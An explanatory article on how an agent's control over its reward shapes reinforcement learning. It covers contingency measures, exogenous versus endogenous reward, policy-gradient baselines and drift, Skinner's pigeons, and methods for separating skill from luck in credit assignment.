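# How Control over Reward Affects Learning in Reinforcement Learning Agents

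## What does it mean for an agent to control its reward?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward later. Often the reward depends only partly on what the program did. A trading program can make money in a rising market almost whatever it buys, just as a rat can receive food on a timer whether or not it presses a lever. Control, or controllability, is the degree to which an agent's reward depends on its own actions. Two agents can receive the same rewards at the same times even if one has full control over them and the other has none.

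### The learning loop

The field's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning* by Sutton and Barto (2018), describes the basic loop in its chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*. The learner is the agent, and everything it interacts with is its environment. At each step the agent observes the current situation, or state, and chooses an action. One step later the environment returns a new state and a reward, which is always a single number. The chapter gives the example of an office robot that collects empty cans. Its state is its battery charge, high or low. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or (when the charge is low) go back to recharge. It receives a reward of +1 for each can and −3 if its battery runs flat and someone has to rescue it.

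A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses actions, usually a probability for each action in each state. The agent tries to maximise the return, which is the total reward that follows from a given moment. This total is usually discounted, so later rewards count for less. With a discount rate γ of 0.9, a can on the next step counts as 1, a can one step later as 0.9, and a can one step after that as 0.81. Discounting keeps the total finite in tasks that never end. γ also sets how far ahead the agent looks, and at γ = 0 only the next reward matters.

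Three quantities built on the return recur throughout the subject, and Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the usual definitions:

- V(s), the state value, is the return the agent can expect from state s if it follows its policy.
- Q(s, a), the action value, is the return it can expect if it first takes action a in state s and follows its policy afterwards.
- A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), the advantage, is how much better action a is expected to turn out than the policy's average action in that state.

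V is the average of Q over the actions, weighted by how often the policy takes each one, so the advantages, weighted the same way, always average to zero. If one action the policy sometimes takes has a positive advantage, another must have a negative one. If all actions lead to the same expected return, every advantage is zero, however large that return is. This matters for training because of how policy-gradient methods work. They make actions more likely in proportion to the reward that followed them, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that they commonly use estimates of the advantage in place of the raw return.

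Here, an agent controls its reward only through the effects of its actions, not by setting the reward directly. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* treats anything the agent cannot change at will as part of the environment, including the computation of the reward, even when it happens inside the robot's own body. The agent may know exactly how the reward works, but that knowledge doesn't give it control, just as someone can understand a Rubik's cube completely and still fail to solve it.

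### Contingency, on four levers

The simplest measure of control comes from psychology. Jenkins and Ward (1965), in *Judgment of Contingency Between Responses and Outcomes*, gave people two buttons and two possible outcomes, and needed a number for how much the choice of button really mattered. They took the difference between the chance of an outcome after one response and its chance after the other. For a single action that an agent can take or leave, this becomes

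contingency = P(reward given the action) − P(reward without it).

Psychologists write this contingency as ΔP. Jenkins and Ward ignored its sign, so their index runs from 0 to 1. Other work keeps the sign, as in *Context and Time in Causal Learning*, where the scale runs from −1 to +1. A lever that produces reward less often when pressed has a negative contingency, but it gives the agent as much control as a positive contingency of the same size, because the agent can get more reward by not pressing it.

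The table compares four levers. With each lever, the agent can receive at most one reward per trial, worth 1, and nothing carries over between trials. The last two columns describe an agent that presses the lever on half of its trials.

| Lever | Reward chance if pressed | Reward chance if not | Contingency | Average reward | Advantage of pressing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
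| Coin-flip | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Always-paying | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Perfect | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

This agent gets the most reward from the lever that always delivers it, but has no control over that reward. The noisy, coin-flip and perfect levers give it the same average reward, though their contingencies range from zero to the maximum. The amount of reward therefore doesn't show how much control the agent has, although people tend to judge control by it. Jenkins and Ward asked participants who were trying to score to rate their control from 0 to 100 after 60 trials. The median rating was 72.5 when the score light came on 80% of the time whichever button they pressed, but 55 when the two buttons had chances of 0.8 and 0.2 of turning it on, a contingency of 0.6.

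For these levers contingency and advantage are closely related. Since the reward is worth 1 and nothing follows it, Q for pressing is simply the reward chance after a press, and the contingency is Q(press) − Q(not press). If the agent presses with probability p, a line of algebra gives

A(press) = (1 − p) × contingency, and A(not press) = −p × contingency.

The contingency depends only on the lever, but the advantage also depends on the policy. As an agent learns to press the perfect lever on every trial, p goes to 1 and the advantage of pressing shrinks to zero, because advantage is measured against the policy's average reward, which now comes from pressing. The advantage of not pressing falls to −1, so the gap between the two actions is still 1 and the agent has as much control as before.

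### Control is not predictability

An agent's control over its reward is different from how reliable that reward is. An agent at the noisy lever can never be sure of its reward, but pressing the lever makes the reward four times as likely. The lever that always gives a reward is perfectly predictable, but the agent has no control over the reward because it comes whatever the agent does.

*Stress-sensitive inference of task controllability* (Ligneul, Mainen and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in which controllability could vary while uncertainty stayed constant. In earlier tasks, the two had changed together. Participants moved among three shapes by choosing among three colours. Under some hidden rules the colour determined which shape was likely to come next, and under others only the previous shape did. The paper compares a driver, who needs to take account of their own hands to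 predict where the car will go, with a passenger, who should ignore their own hands and watch the driver's. Similarly, an "actor" model of the world includes one's own actions among the predictors, and a "spectator" model leaves them out. Control is how much better the actor model predicts what happens next.

Transfer entropy measures exactly how much knowing the action adds to a prediction of what comes next. It is the uncertainty about what comes next when only the current state is known, minus the uncertainty that remains when the action is also known. This uncertainty, called entropy, is measured in bits, and a fair coin toss has one bit. For an agent that presses half the time, the reward from the noisy lever has 1 bit of uncertainty before the action is known and about 0.72 bits after, so the transfer entropy is about 0.28 bits. At the perfect lever, knowing the action removes the whole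 bit. Transfer entropy is zero at both the coin-flip lever, where the uncertainty stays at 1 bit, and the always-paying lever, where there is no uncertainty to begin with.

Ligneul and colleagues point out that the measure works only if the agent varies its actions. An agent that presses the perfect lever every time always gets a reward, just as it would at the lever that always delivers one, so its experience can't distinguish the two. Contingency still depends on what would have happened if the agent had acted differently, even if it never does.

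### When actions pay off later

Contingency as defined so far relates one action to the reward immediately after it, so over a sequence of actions it can miss almost all of an action's effect on later reward. The natural extension is to compare Q across actions, since Q includes all the reward that follows. The agent has control over its expected return from a state if and only if the actions available there differ in Q.

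A small grid world in *Finite Markov Decision Processes* shows the difference. The agent moves north, south, east or west on a five-by-five grid. Trying to leave the grid gives a reward of −1, and most other moves give 0. One special square in the top row gives +10 for any move, then sends the agent to the bottom row. All four actions on that square have the same Q and an advantage of zero, so the agent has no control over its expected return there. But it can influence whether it reaches the square. For an agent that moves at random with γ = 0.9, the chapter gives the corner just west of the square a state value of 3.3, and the action values follow from its figures. Moving east gives no immediate reward but leads to the special square, whose value is 8.8, so its Q is 0.9 × 8.8, or about 7.9. North and west both hit the wall and have a Q of about 2.0, and south has a Q of about 1.4. Moving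 east therefore has an advantage of about 4.6, all of it from a reward that the agent can't influence once it gets there.

So an agent can control whether it reaches a state that gives reward, even if its actions in that state don't affect the reward. Its control can also depend on what it will do afterwards. Suppose a first choice, which gives no reward itself, leads either to a room with the perfect lever or to a room with the coin-flip lever. An agent that presses at random in both rooms expects 0.5 in each, so its first choice makes no difference. Once it has learned to press the perfect lever every time, it expects 1 in that room and still 0.5 in the other, so its first choice now matters even though the environment hasn't changed. Differences in Q measure the agent's control under its current policy, which can be less than its control under a better one.

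### Partial control

Most rewards outside the laboratory have an exogenous part, which comes from processes that the agent's actions cannot change, and an endogenous part, which is the rest. In *Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, Dietterich, Trimponias and Chen (2018) proved that when the reward is the sum of these two parts, the problem splits into a process with no actions, which accumulates the exogenous reward, and an ordinary decision problem with only the endogenous reward. A policy that is best for this decision problem is also best for the original problem.

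Suppose each trial with the noisy lever also gives the agent an extra reward of 0 or 10, decided by a coin toss it can't influence. The extra reward averages 5, so pressing is now worth 5.8 and not pressing 5.2. The difference is still 0.6, and for an agent that presses half the time, the advantage of pressing is still 0.3. But the coin toss now accounts for about 99% of the variance in the agent's reward. Whether the agent's control counts as large or small therefore depends on whether we measure the difference its actions make to its average reward or the share of the variance they explain.

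Free rewards lower the contingency when each trial still allows at most one reward. Suppose a free reward arrives half the time. The chance of reward at the noisy lever becomes 0.9 with a press and 0.6 without. The contingency falls from 0.6 to 0.3 because many presses are now followed by a reward that would have come anyway. Psychologists use this procedure, called contingency degradation, to test whether a person or animal notices that an action matters less. *Action-Outcome Knowledge Dissociates From Behavior in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder Following Contingency Degradation* describes how enough free outcomes can make the contingency negative.

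Adding a constant c to every reward can change which actions are best if the agent can affect how long the task lasts. In a task that never ends, the constant raises every state's value by c / (1 − γ) and leaves all comparisons between actions unchanged. In a task that can end, the agent's actions may determine how many times it collects the constant, and therefore the total bonus. For example, a maze runner that loses 1 per step should hurry to the exit. If we add 2 to every reward, the runner gains 1 per step and does best by never leaving.

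### Facts the agent cannot change but should not ignore

The weather is exogenous, meaning that a person deciding whether to carry an umbrella cannot control it, but it still affects which choice is better. Suppose staying dry gives a reward of 1 and carrying the umbrella subtracts 0.2. On a wet day, carrying it yields 0.8 and leaving it at home yields 0; on a dry day, the rewards are 0.8 and 1. A person who sees the sky therefore does better than one who does not. Someone who has to decide without looking should carry the umbrella whenever the chance of rain is above 20%. Now suppose the person also enjoys sunshine, which adds 3 to the reward on every dry day, with or without the umbrella. This exogenous reward makes dry days better but does not affect whether the person should carry the umbrella.

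An agent can leave exogenous reward out of its decisions, as in the split that Dietterich and colleagues proved, but it often has to account for exogenous facts, even though it controls neither. *Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Exogenous Dynamics* (Maran, Salaorni and Restelli, 2026) gives several examples, including a reservoir manager who cannot influence the inflow of water but needs to consider it when deciding how much to release. *Exploiting Exogenous Structure for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2024) works through a similar case, in which the right amount for a shop to stock depends on customer demand.

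A learner that keeps only what it can control, or only what it can predict, will discard facts that it can't control or predict, even if they determine the best action. Pendharkar (2026), in *Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features*, showed this in small artificial environments. The images contained a patch that was on or off at random, regardless of the agent's actions, and the best action was always the one that matched the patch. Networks that learned to predict their own future internal states, with no reward signal, kept almost no trace of the patch. A simple classifier reading the patch from those states was right 51% of the time, against 50% for guessing. A variant built to favour controllable features did no better, at 52%. When the training also included the reward, the classifier was right every time.

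### Holding the reward fixed

In ordinary learning, an agent with more control usually gets more reward too, so the standard way to separate the effects of control and reward is yoking. One learner earns rewards through its own actions, and a second receives the same rewards whatever it does. In *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity*, Schulz (2026) applied this design, previously used in experiments on dogs, to copies of a language model.

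## How do rewards outside an agent's control affect what it learns?

A reward that doesn't depend on the agent's actions gives no information about which action is better. But most learning algorithms receive only the sum of the rewards the agent controls and those it doesn't, and they adjust the policy in response to the whole sum. The effects of the uncontrolled rewards cancel out over many trials, but over a few trials they can change the policy as much as a real difference between actions would.

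### The policy gradient

The cancellation follows from the policy-gradient update itself. Take a single choice with no consequences beyond its immediate reward. The policy picks action a with probability π(a), which depends on adjustable numbers θ, called parameters. If r(a) is the mean reward of action a, the policy's average reward is

J = Σ π(a) r(a).

The gradient, written ∇, says how fast a quantity changes as each parameter increases. Only the probabilities depend on θ, so ∇J = Σ r(a) ∇π(a). The agent can't compute this sum directly, because on each trial it sees a reward R for only the action it took. But ∇π(a) equals π(a) ∇log π(a), which turns the sum into an average over the actions that the policy actually takes:

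∇J = Σ π(a) r(a) ∇log π(a) = average of R ∇log π(a).

After each trial, the agent can add α R ∇log π(a) to θ, where α is a small step size. On average, this update increases the expected reward.

Suppose part of the reward, X, is independent of the action. Its average contribution to the update is E[X] multiplied by Σ π(a) ∇log π(a). This sum equals Σ ∇π(a), the gradient of the total probability. The total probability is always one, so its gradient is zero, and X contributes nothing on average, however large X is.

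A reward the agent can't control still contributes to the policy-gradient update on any single trial. Suppose one parameter θ sets the probability p of pressing a lever, with p = 1/(1 + e^−θ). Then ∇log π(a) is 1 − p after a press and −p after a trial without one. If the agent presses with probability 1/2 and receives a reward of 1 whether or not it presses, each press raises θ by α/2 and each non-press lowers it by α/2, where α is the learning rate. These changes cancel only if the agent happens to press on exactly half the trials.

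The agent can remove some of this noise by subtracting a baseline, a number b, from the reward before updating. As long as b doesn't depend on the action, it leaves the average update unchanged for the same reason that X does. With a baseline of 1, the lever whose reward is always 1 no longer changes the policy. Noise from a fluctuating reward is harder to remove. The table shows the mean and standard deviation of a single update, before multiplying by α, for an agent that presses the noisy lever half the time. The reward from this lever is 1 with probability 0.8 after a press and 0.2 otherwise, and the coin toss adds 0 or 10 to it.

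| Baseline | Mean update | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.15 | 3.7 |
| Average reward (5.5) | 0.15 | 2.5 |
| Average reward given the toss (0.5 or 10.5) | 0.15 | 0.2 |

A constant baseline removes the average of the exogenous reward but leaves its fluctuations. To remove those too, the agent has to observe the coin toss. It can do so before or after acting, because its action can't affect how the coin lands.

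### What the noise costs

Suppose two actions have mean rewards that differ by 0.1, and each reward has standard deviation σ. After n trials of each action, the measured difference in mean reward has a standard error of σ√(2/n). A common rule of thumb is that the difference should be at least two standard errors. Solving 0.1 = 2σ√(2/n) gives n = 800σ², so the agent needs about 800 trials of each action when σ is 1 and 8 when σ is 0.1.

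The coin toss has a similar effect on the noisy lever. Pressing is worth 0.6 more than not pressing, a large difference. By the same rule, about 4 trials of each action would be enough without the toss, but with it the agent needs about 560.

### Drifting towards an arbitrary action

An agent that learns from too few trials may come to prefer one action by chance. In the earlier lever example, the agent gets the same reward whether or not it presses. Suppose it has no baseline, a large step size of 1, and a 50% chance of pressing at the start. A first press raises that probability to 62%, a second to 71% and a third to 76%. The chance of three presses in a row is 22%, and by symmetry so is the chance of three non-presses. After three trials, there is therefore a 44% chance that the agent prefers one action by about three to one. The policy has no average tendency to return to even odds, because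 the expected change in θ is zero at every value of θ.

Smaller steps slow both the drift and real learning. More trials favour real learning, because a true difference between actions moves θ roughly in proportion to the number of trials, while noise moves it roughly in proportion to the square root of that number.

The choice of baseline also matters here, apart from its effect on variance. With a low baseline, almost every reward counts as better than expected, so the agent becomes more likely to repeat whatever it did. Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, call this committal behaviour. With a high baseline, the agent becomes less likely to repeat what it just did, which can slow learning but makes it harder for the agent to get stuck.

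To separate the baseline's effect from that of variance, one experiment compared a higher and a lower baseline that gave equally noisy updates. The agent chose among three actions with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, and its initial policy took the worst action about 88% of the time. It learned by natural policy gradient, which here divides each update by the probability of the action taken, so rare actions cause large changes. In all fifteen runs with the higher baseline, the agent settled on the best action. With the lower baseline, it settled on the 0.7 action in some runs.

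A simpler experiment by Chung and colleagues used two actions, with rewards of 1 and 0, and a baseline of −1. Subtracting −1 is the same as adding a free reward of 1 to every trial, so the experiment directly tests the effect of an uncontrolled reward. In 100 runs of 200 steps, the agent settled on the worse action 5%, 14% or 22% of the time, more often with larger step sizes. Chung and colleagues also proved that with any fixed negative baseline, the agent has some chance of choosing the worse action forever, because each repetition makes that action more likely, and quickly enough that the agent may never try the other one.

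This permanent trap occurs with natural policy gradient, but Chung and colleagues proved that ordinary policy gradient converges to the better action in the same two-action problem. Reducing variance does not reliably prevent the trap. They constructed a case with three actions where the baseline with the least variance could leave the agent stuck, while a noisier baseline always led it to the best action. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) shows that the variance of natural policy gradient has no upper limit with or without a baseline. Even so, using the policy's average reward as the baseline, with suitably chosen step sizes, guarantees that the agent eventually finds the best action. This baseline makes the updates less aggressive, so no action becomes rare so quickly that the agent stops trying it.

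### Pigeons fed by the clock

Evidence of what looks like the same drift in animals dates to 1948. In *'Superstition' in the Pigeon*, Skinner put hungry pigeons in a cage where a clock presented food at regular intervals, typically every 15 seconds, whatever they did. Six of the eight birds developed a habit clear enough that two observers counting it got the same totals. One turned counter-clockwise between feedings, another thrust its head into an upper corner of the cage, and two swung their heads like pendulums.

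Skinner attributed the behavior to accidental reinforcement. The bird tends to repeat whatever it happens to be doing when food arrives, which makes it more likely to be doing the same thing at the next delivery. One bird that had learned to hop from side to side made more than 10,000 responses after the food stopped. It resumed hopping when the food returned. After the food stopped and restarted a second time, the bird began walking around the cage instead, as one might expect if chance determined the particular movement.

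Later experimenters doubted that pigeons learn such behaviour through accidental pairings with food. Staddon and Simmelhag (1971), in *The "Superstition" Experiment*, found that their pigeons all came to peck at the wall near the food shortly before it was due, and argued that anticipating food brings out this behaviour. Timberlake and Lucas (1985), in *The Basis of Superstitious Behavior*, repeated the procedure with four pigeons in a larger chamber. These birds did not peck at the wall, but they behaved almost identically to one another. Within the first two sessions, they began to step, bob and bump along the hopper wall until the next delivery, often after circling away from the hopper when they had eaten. When the hopper was in the middle of the floor, birds circled around it as if foraging on the ground.

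Accidental rewards should have reinforced different movements in different birds, so this similarity is strong evidence against Skinner's account as the main explanation. Timberlake and Lucas concluded that regular food brings out parts of the pigeon's natural feeding behaviour. They also found that making food depend on a response could change the behaviour within limits. The drift in policy gradients follows from the update rule, whichever explanation is right, but the pigeons are only weak evidence that animals drift in the same way.

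### Subtracting the exogenous reward

If an agent could identify the part of its reward that it doesn't control, it could leave that part out of its updates. *Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* sets out when this is possible and when it helps. Dietterich, Trimponias and Chen divide the state into an exogenous part x and an endogenous part e. The next x depends only on the current x, while the next e can depend on e, x and the action. They also assume that the reward is a sum,

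R = R_exo(x) + R_end(e, x, a).

The optimal value then splits in the same way, into V_exo(x) + V_end(e, x). The proof works backwards from the last step. At each step the agent picks the action with the highest value, and V_exo doesn't affect the choice because it is the same for every action.

The endogenous reward may still depend on the exogenous state x, as the reward for carrying an umbrella depends on the weather. The assumption that the total reward is the sum of an exogenous part and an endogenous part matters when an exogenous quantity multiplies the effect of an action. For example, an investor's profit is the change in price times the number of shares held. No part of this profit depends on the price alone, so there is no exogenous reward to subtract.

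Subtracting the exogenous reward doesn't always reduce noise. The variance of the total return is

Var(exo) + Var(end) + 2 Cov(exo, end),

where the covariance is negative if one part tends to be high when the other is low. Removing the exogenous part therefore lowers the variance only if Var(exo) > −2 Cov(exo, end). If the parts are unrelated, any exogenous variance at all is enough. But suppose a shop earns 10 from umbrellas on each wet day and receives a fixed payment of 10 on each dry day. Its total income is always 10. Subtracting the payment leaves an income that jumps between 0 and 10, and the owner now has a noisier signal to learn from.

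Dietterich and colleagues derived the condition for the number of trials needed to estimate how good a fixed policy is. An upper bound on this number is proportional to the variance of the return. Improving a policy involves more than evaluating it, so they also tested the condition in learning experiments. In one, they deliberately violated the condition by using an exogenous variance of 0.235, below the threshold of 0.388. As expected, an agent given the true endogenous reward learned more slowly than one given the full reward.

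Their most practical test was a simulated mobile phone network, built from five days of hourly data on 105 cells. The agent set the signal strength at which users could switch frequency bands, and its reward fell as the percentage of users with low bandwidth rose. That percentage depended heavily on how many people were using the network, which the agent couldn't influence. The program had to identify the exogenous parts of the state from recorded data. It searched for combinations of variables whose next values were no easier to predict with knowledge of the action or the rest of the state. It then estimated how much of the reward these combinations explained and trained the agent on the remainder. This agent learned in 165 steps. By then, an agent trained on the full reward had made only 73% of the same improvement, and it needed 90 more steps to catch up.

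### No need to explore the weather

Exogenous processes also affect how much an agent needs to explore, that is, to try actions that currently look worse to learn about them. For example, a reservoir manager learns as much about rainfall by releasing a little water as by releasing a lot. Maran and colleagues designed two learning algorithms that use this fact. A standard algorithm estimates what happens next separately for each combination of state and action, so it has to keep trying combinations it has rarely seen. Their first algorithm, ExAVI, only counts how often each exogenous state follows another. Those counts grow at the same rate whatever the agent does, so the agent can always take the action that currently looks best.

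They measured the benefit by regret, the total reward that an agent loses while learning compared with the best policy. Suppose there are K episodes of H steps, A actions, S_exo exogenous states and S_endo endogenous ones. For the standard algorithm UCBVI, the leading term in the upper bound on regret is

H²√(S_exo S_endo A K),

ignoring logarithmic factors. For ExAVI it falls to

H²√(S_exo K).

The leading term of the regret bound doesn't depend on the number of endogenous states or actions. In one of their test problems, with 101 endogenous states and 101 actions, this makes the term 101 times smaller. The bound is a worst-case guarantee, so learning won't necessarily be 101 times faster. Maran and colleagues also proved that in some problems, any algorithm's regret must grow with √(S_exo K). The agent still has to learn how the exogenous process behaves, though it can do so without exploring.

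All of this assumes that the agent already knows how its actions affect the endogenous state. For a reservoir, that is mostly arithmetic, since the new water level is the old one plus the inflow minus the release, but a robot may not yet know how its own arm moves. *Is Pure Exploitation Sufficient in Exogenous MDPs with Linear Function Approximation?* (Liang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) proves that an agent that knows both the effects of its actions and the reward rule never needs to explore, because it can work out from each observed exogenous event what every other action would have earned. The paper also proves that if the agent lacks either, always taking the action that looks best can lose it a fixed amount per episode indefinitely, because it may never try the better action and has no other way to learn what that action does.

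In one experiment by Maran and colleagues, a taxi carried passengers around a five-by-five grid where traffic blocked three points at random. ExAVI reached the best policy within a few episodes, while UCBVI took thousands. But ExAVI started with full knowledge of how the taxi moves, which UCBVI had to learn, so the gap reflects that knowledge as well as ExAVI's reduced need to explore.

The other main experiment tested the second algorithm, ExAQ, on selling up to 100 shares by the end of the day at prices the agent couldn't influence. ExAQ uses each observed price change to update its estimates for every combination of action and number of shares held. It converged within roughly 10 to 100 episodes. Ordinary Q-learning, which updates only the combination it has just experienced, improved slowly. PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method, reached a similar final return but was unstable during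 training. ExAQ and the first algorithm both store a separate value for every state, which limits them to fairly small problems, and both need to observe the exogenous state in full.

### Does ignoring the uncontrollable lose information?

Liang and colleagues object that an agent that filters out what it can't control may discard something it needs. They raise this objection against Dietterich's decomposition and against the method in *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Exogenous Information* (Efroni, Foster and colleagues, 2022). Neither method has this problem under its own assumptions. Dietterich and colleagues removed only the exogenous reward, and in their experiments every agent still observed the whole state. Efroni and colleagues do remove exogenous parts of the state, but they assume that these parts, like birds flying over a hiker on a forest trail, affect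 neither the reward nor anything the agent controls.

The objection does apply when the agent can't observe exogenous facts that matter to its decision. *Exploiting Exogenous Structure for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* shows that the lowest achievable regret grows as H√(rK) when the agent can observe the exogenous state and as Hr√K when it can't, where r measures the complexity of the exogenous influence. With r = 100, the second rate is ten times the first. A shop's own decisions can cause this problem, because once it sells out it can't see how many more customers would have bought something.

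An agent may also lose information about things it can't affect when it compresses what it observes. In Pendharkar's experiments, networks trained only to predict dropped the patch that determined the best action. Enlarging their internal representation from 16 to 1,024 numbers hardly helped, since a classifier could read the patch from it only 56% of the time, little better than guessing. Networks trained to reconstruct the whole image kept the patch, but they also kept every irrelevant feature.

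Finding out what an agent controls is a separate problem, and passive observation can give the wrong answer. If a hidden process affects both the agent's actions and a sensor reading, the two will be correlated even if the actions have no effect on the reading. *Discovering What You Can Control* (Liu, Cheng and Bogdan, 2026) solves this by intervention. Its method runs 80 short trials with an ordinary, patterned policy and 80 with completely random actions, then tests whether the amount each sensor reading changes over time differs between the two sets. Random actions break any link with the hidden process, so the actions must affect any reading that still responds. The method keeps those readings and hides the rest from the agent.

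Liu and colleagues tested their interventional method on simulated robots with up to 100 irrelevant readings added to the real ones. In 11 of 12 settings, the agent using this method did about as well as one that received only the real readings, though in one of these, a hopping task, both scored close to zero. The clearest result came from a reaching task with 50 irrelevant readings, where the agent scored 12 with all the readings, at most 12 with three methods that selected readings by passive statistics, and 929 with the interventional method. When a hidden process was added that influenced both the actions and the irrelevant readings, selection by correlation let in 8.5 of the 12 irrelevant readings on average, while the accuracy of the interventional method hardly changed.

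Hiding the irrelevant readings in these tests was safe because they had no bearing on the reward. The same procedure would hide Pendharkar's patch, because random actions don't change it, and the agent would lose the one fact it needed to choose correctly. An agent can learn which exogenous facts are worth keeping only from the reward. In Pendharkar's small artificial environments, the classifier could read the patch 77% of the time with rewards on only 2% of the training examples.

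## How can a learning algorithm tell skill from luck?

An agent that wins after a hundred moves has to work out which moves, if any, helped it win. This is the credit assignment problem. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Mesnard, Weber et al., 2021) illustrates it with Alice, who joins a soccer game with strangers. She plays badly, but her teammate Megan is very good and scores the winning goal. Ordinary policy-gradient training would make everything Alice did more likely, including her mistakes. This error averages out over enough games with good and bad teammates, as does the effect of any other reward outside the agent's control. Several methods try to remove the error from each game instead.

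### Splitting a return into skill and luck

Pan and Schölkopf (2024), in *Skill or Luck?*, treat the environment's randomness as the moves of an imaginary second player, nature. The agent picks an action, then nature picks what happens next. Each player's move can raise or lower the return that the agent should expect. The agent's move changes it from V(s) to Q(s, a), and this change is the advantage, A. Nature's move changes it from Q(s, a) to r + γV(next state), which is the reward that actually arrived plus the value of the state that actually followed. Adding up all the changes gives

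return = V(s₀) + Σ γᵗ Aₜ + Σ γᵗ Lₜ, where Lₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − Q(sₜ, aₜ).

The first term is the starting value, the second is skill and the third is luck. The proof takes two lines, because Q cancels within each step and V cancels between steps:

Aₜ + Lₜ = [Q(sₜ, aₜ) − V(sₜ)] + [rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − Q(sₜ, aₜ)] = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

Σ γᵗ (Aₜ + Lₜ) = Σ γᵗ rₜ + [γV(s₁) − V(s₀)] + [γ²V(s₂) − γV(s₁)] + … = return − V(s₀)

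Every value after V(s₀) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these values cancel. In Pan and Schölkopf's version, the state and action determine the reward, so luck enters only through the next state. Defining luck as r + γV − Q also covers random rewards.

The noisy lever gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.8 after a press and 0.2 otherwise, so V is 0.5 for an agent that presses half the time. If the agent presses and gets the reward, the return of 1 splits into 0.5 (V) + 0.3 (the choice) + 0.2 (luck). If it presses and gets nothing, the return of 0 splits into 0.5 + 0.3 − 0.8, a good choice with bad luck. If it doesn't press but gets the reward anyway, the return is again 1, but it splits into 0.5 − 0.3 + 0.8, a bad choice with good luck.

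"Skill" has a narrow meaning in this formula. An agent that always presses the perfect lever has a skill term of zero, because the starting value already accounts for all its ability.

The formula also assumes that V and Q are known, but a learning agent has to estimate them from the same noisy returns they are used to explain. Pan and Schölkopf do this by regression, fitting values, advantages and luck terms that add up to the observed returns. The advantages in each state must average to zero over the policy, and the luck terms after each action must average to zero over what could happen next. The second constraint is harder to meet because it requires knowing how likely each next state was, so they trained a separate network to model these probabilities.

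The experiments used MinAtar, a set of five simplified Atari games, and trained each agent for 10 million frames. One comparison agent left out the luck terms, and another left out both the luck terms and the advantages. In the deterministic games, the agent without luck terms did as well as the full method, as expected, but the agent without either did much worse. In the games with random events, the full method did best, the agent without luck terms came second and the agent without either came last.

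### A choice between a skill branch and a luck branch

*Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) describes a problem called SkillLuck that shows what this kind of accounting can and can't do. The agent's first action picks one of two branches. On the skill branch, its last action determines whether it gets a reward of 1 or 0. On the luck branch, a coin flip determines the reward. The actions in between have no effect. If there is no discounting, the coin is flipped as the agent enters the luck branch, and the agent initially chooses every action at random, then each branch has an expected return of 0.5, and the returns split as follows.

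| Episode | Return | Starting value | Advantage of first action | Advantage of last action | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill branch, right last action | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Skill branch, wrong last action | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Luck branch, heads | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Luck branch, tails | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

The split correctly attributes one win to the last action and the other to the coin. But it attributes nothing to the first action in any row, even though choosing the skill branch is part of the best policy. As with the earlier choice between two rooms, the first action matters only once the agent has learned what to do afterwards.

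If the agent gets the last action right with probability q and picks between the branches at random, the advantage of choosing skill is (q − 0.5)/2, which is 0.2 when q is 0.9. An agent that drifts towards the luck branch early on by chance gets little practice at the last action, so its success rate on the skill branch stays near 0.5. This can delay its learning to prefer skill.

### Using what the agent finds out later

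A baseline can remove the noise from a coin toss if the agent observes the toss. Mesnard and colleagues extend this idea to anything the agent finds out after acting. Alice didn't know before the game how good Megan was, but she knows afterwards. If her baseline takes this into account, it will predict an almost certain win, and the victory will hardly change her policy. Mesnard and colleagues call the method counterfactual credit assignment because it estimates what the return would have been in the same circumstances if the agent had acted differently.

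The hindsight information must be independent of the action being credited, given the state in which the agent took it. Mesnard and colleagues proved that under this condition the average update is unchanged and the estimated advantage is at least as precise as one with an ordinary baseline. If the information reveals which action the agent took, the baseline can predict the return including that action's effect. Subtracting the baseline then leaves nothing to learn from, and the agent treats an outcome it controlled as pure chance. Mesnard and colleagues compare this failure to learned helplessness.

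Suitable information comes from a network trained to summarise the rest of the episode in a way that helps predict the return. A second network predicts the agent's action from that summary. Training penalises the first network whenever the summary makes this prediction better than the policy's own probabilities would allow.

In one test the agent saw a number between −10 and 10 and had to choose the same number. Its reward was minus the squared error, plus random noise. It also received feedback that mixed the number, its choice and the noise. As the noise grew, ordinary policy gradient did much worse, while the counterfactual method was generally unaffected. With very little noise, the counterfactual method did worse than it should have, because its summary still contained a little information about the action and it attributed part of the agent's success to chance.

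A harder test, Key-to-Door, has three rooms. The agent can pick up a key in the first, for no reward, and collect ten apples in the second. In the third, it can open a door for a reward of 1 if it has the key. In the high-variance version, each apple is worth either 1 or 10, with the value set at random for each episode, so the total reward from apples varies by far more than the door is worth. An ordinary actor-critic agent, which learns a value function alongside its policy, needed about 3 billion steps to reach an 80% chance of opening the door. The counterfactual method learned much faster. In the low-variance version, where every apple is worth 1, both solved the task perfectly.

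An older family of methods works backwards from the outcome. Hindsight credit assignment, introduced by Harutyunyan and colleagues in 2019, compares the probability that an action was taken, given the outcome, with the probability that the policy would choose it. When an agent presses the noisy lever half the time, 80% of its rewards follow a press, so the ratio of these probabilities is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6. For the coin-flip lever the ratio is 1, because knowing the reward doesn't change the probability that the agent pressed the lever. In Mesnard and colleagues' tests, two versions of this method performed poorly even in the low-variance Key-to-Door task, possibly because they depend heavily on a learned estimate of these probabilities.

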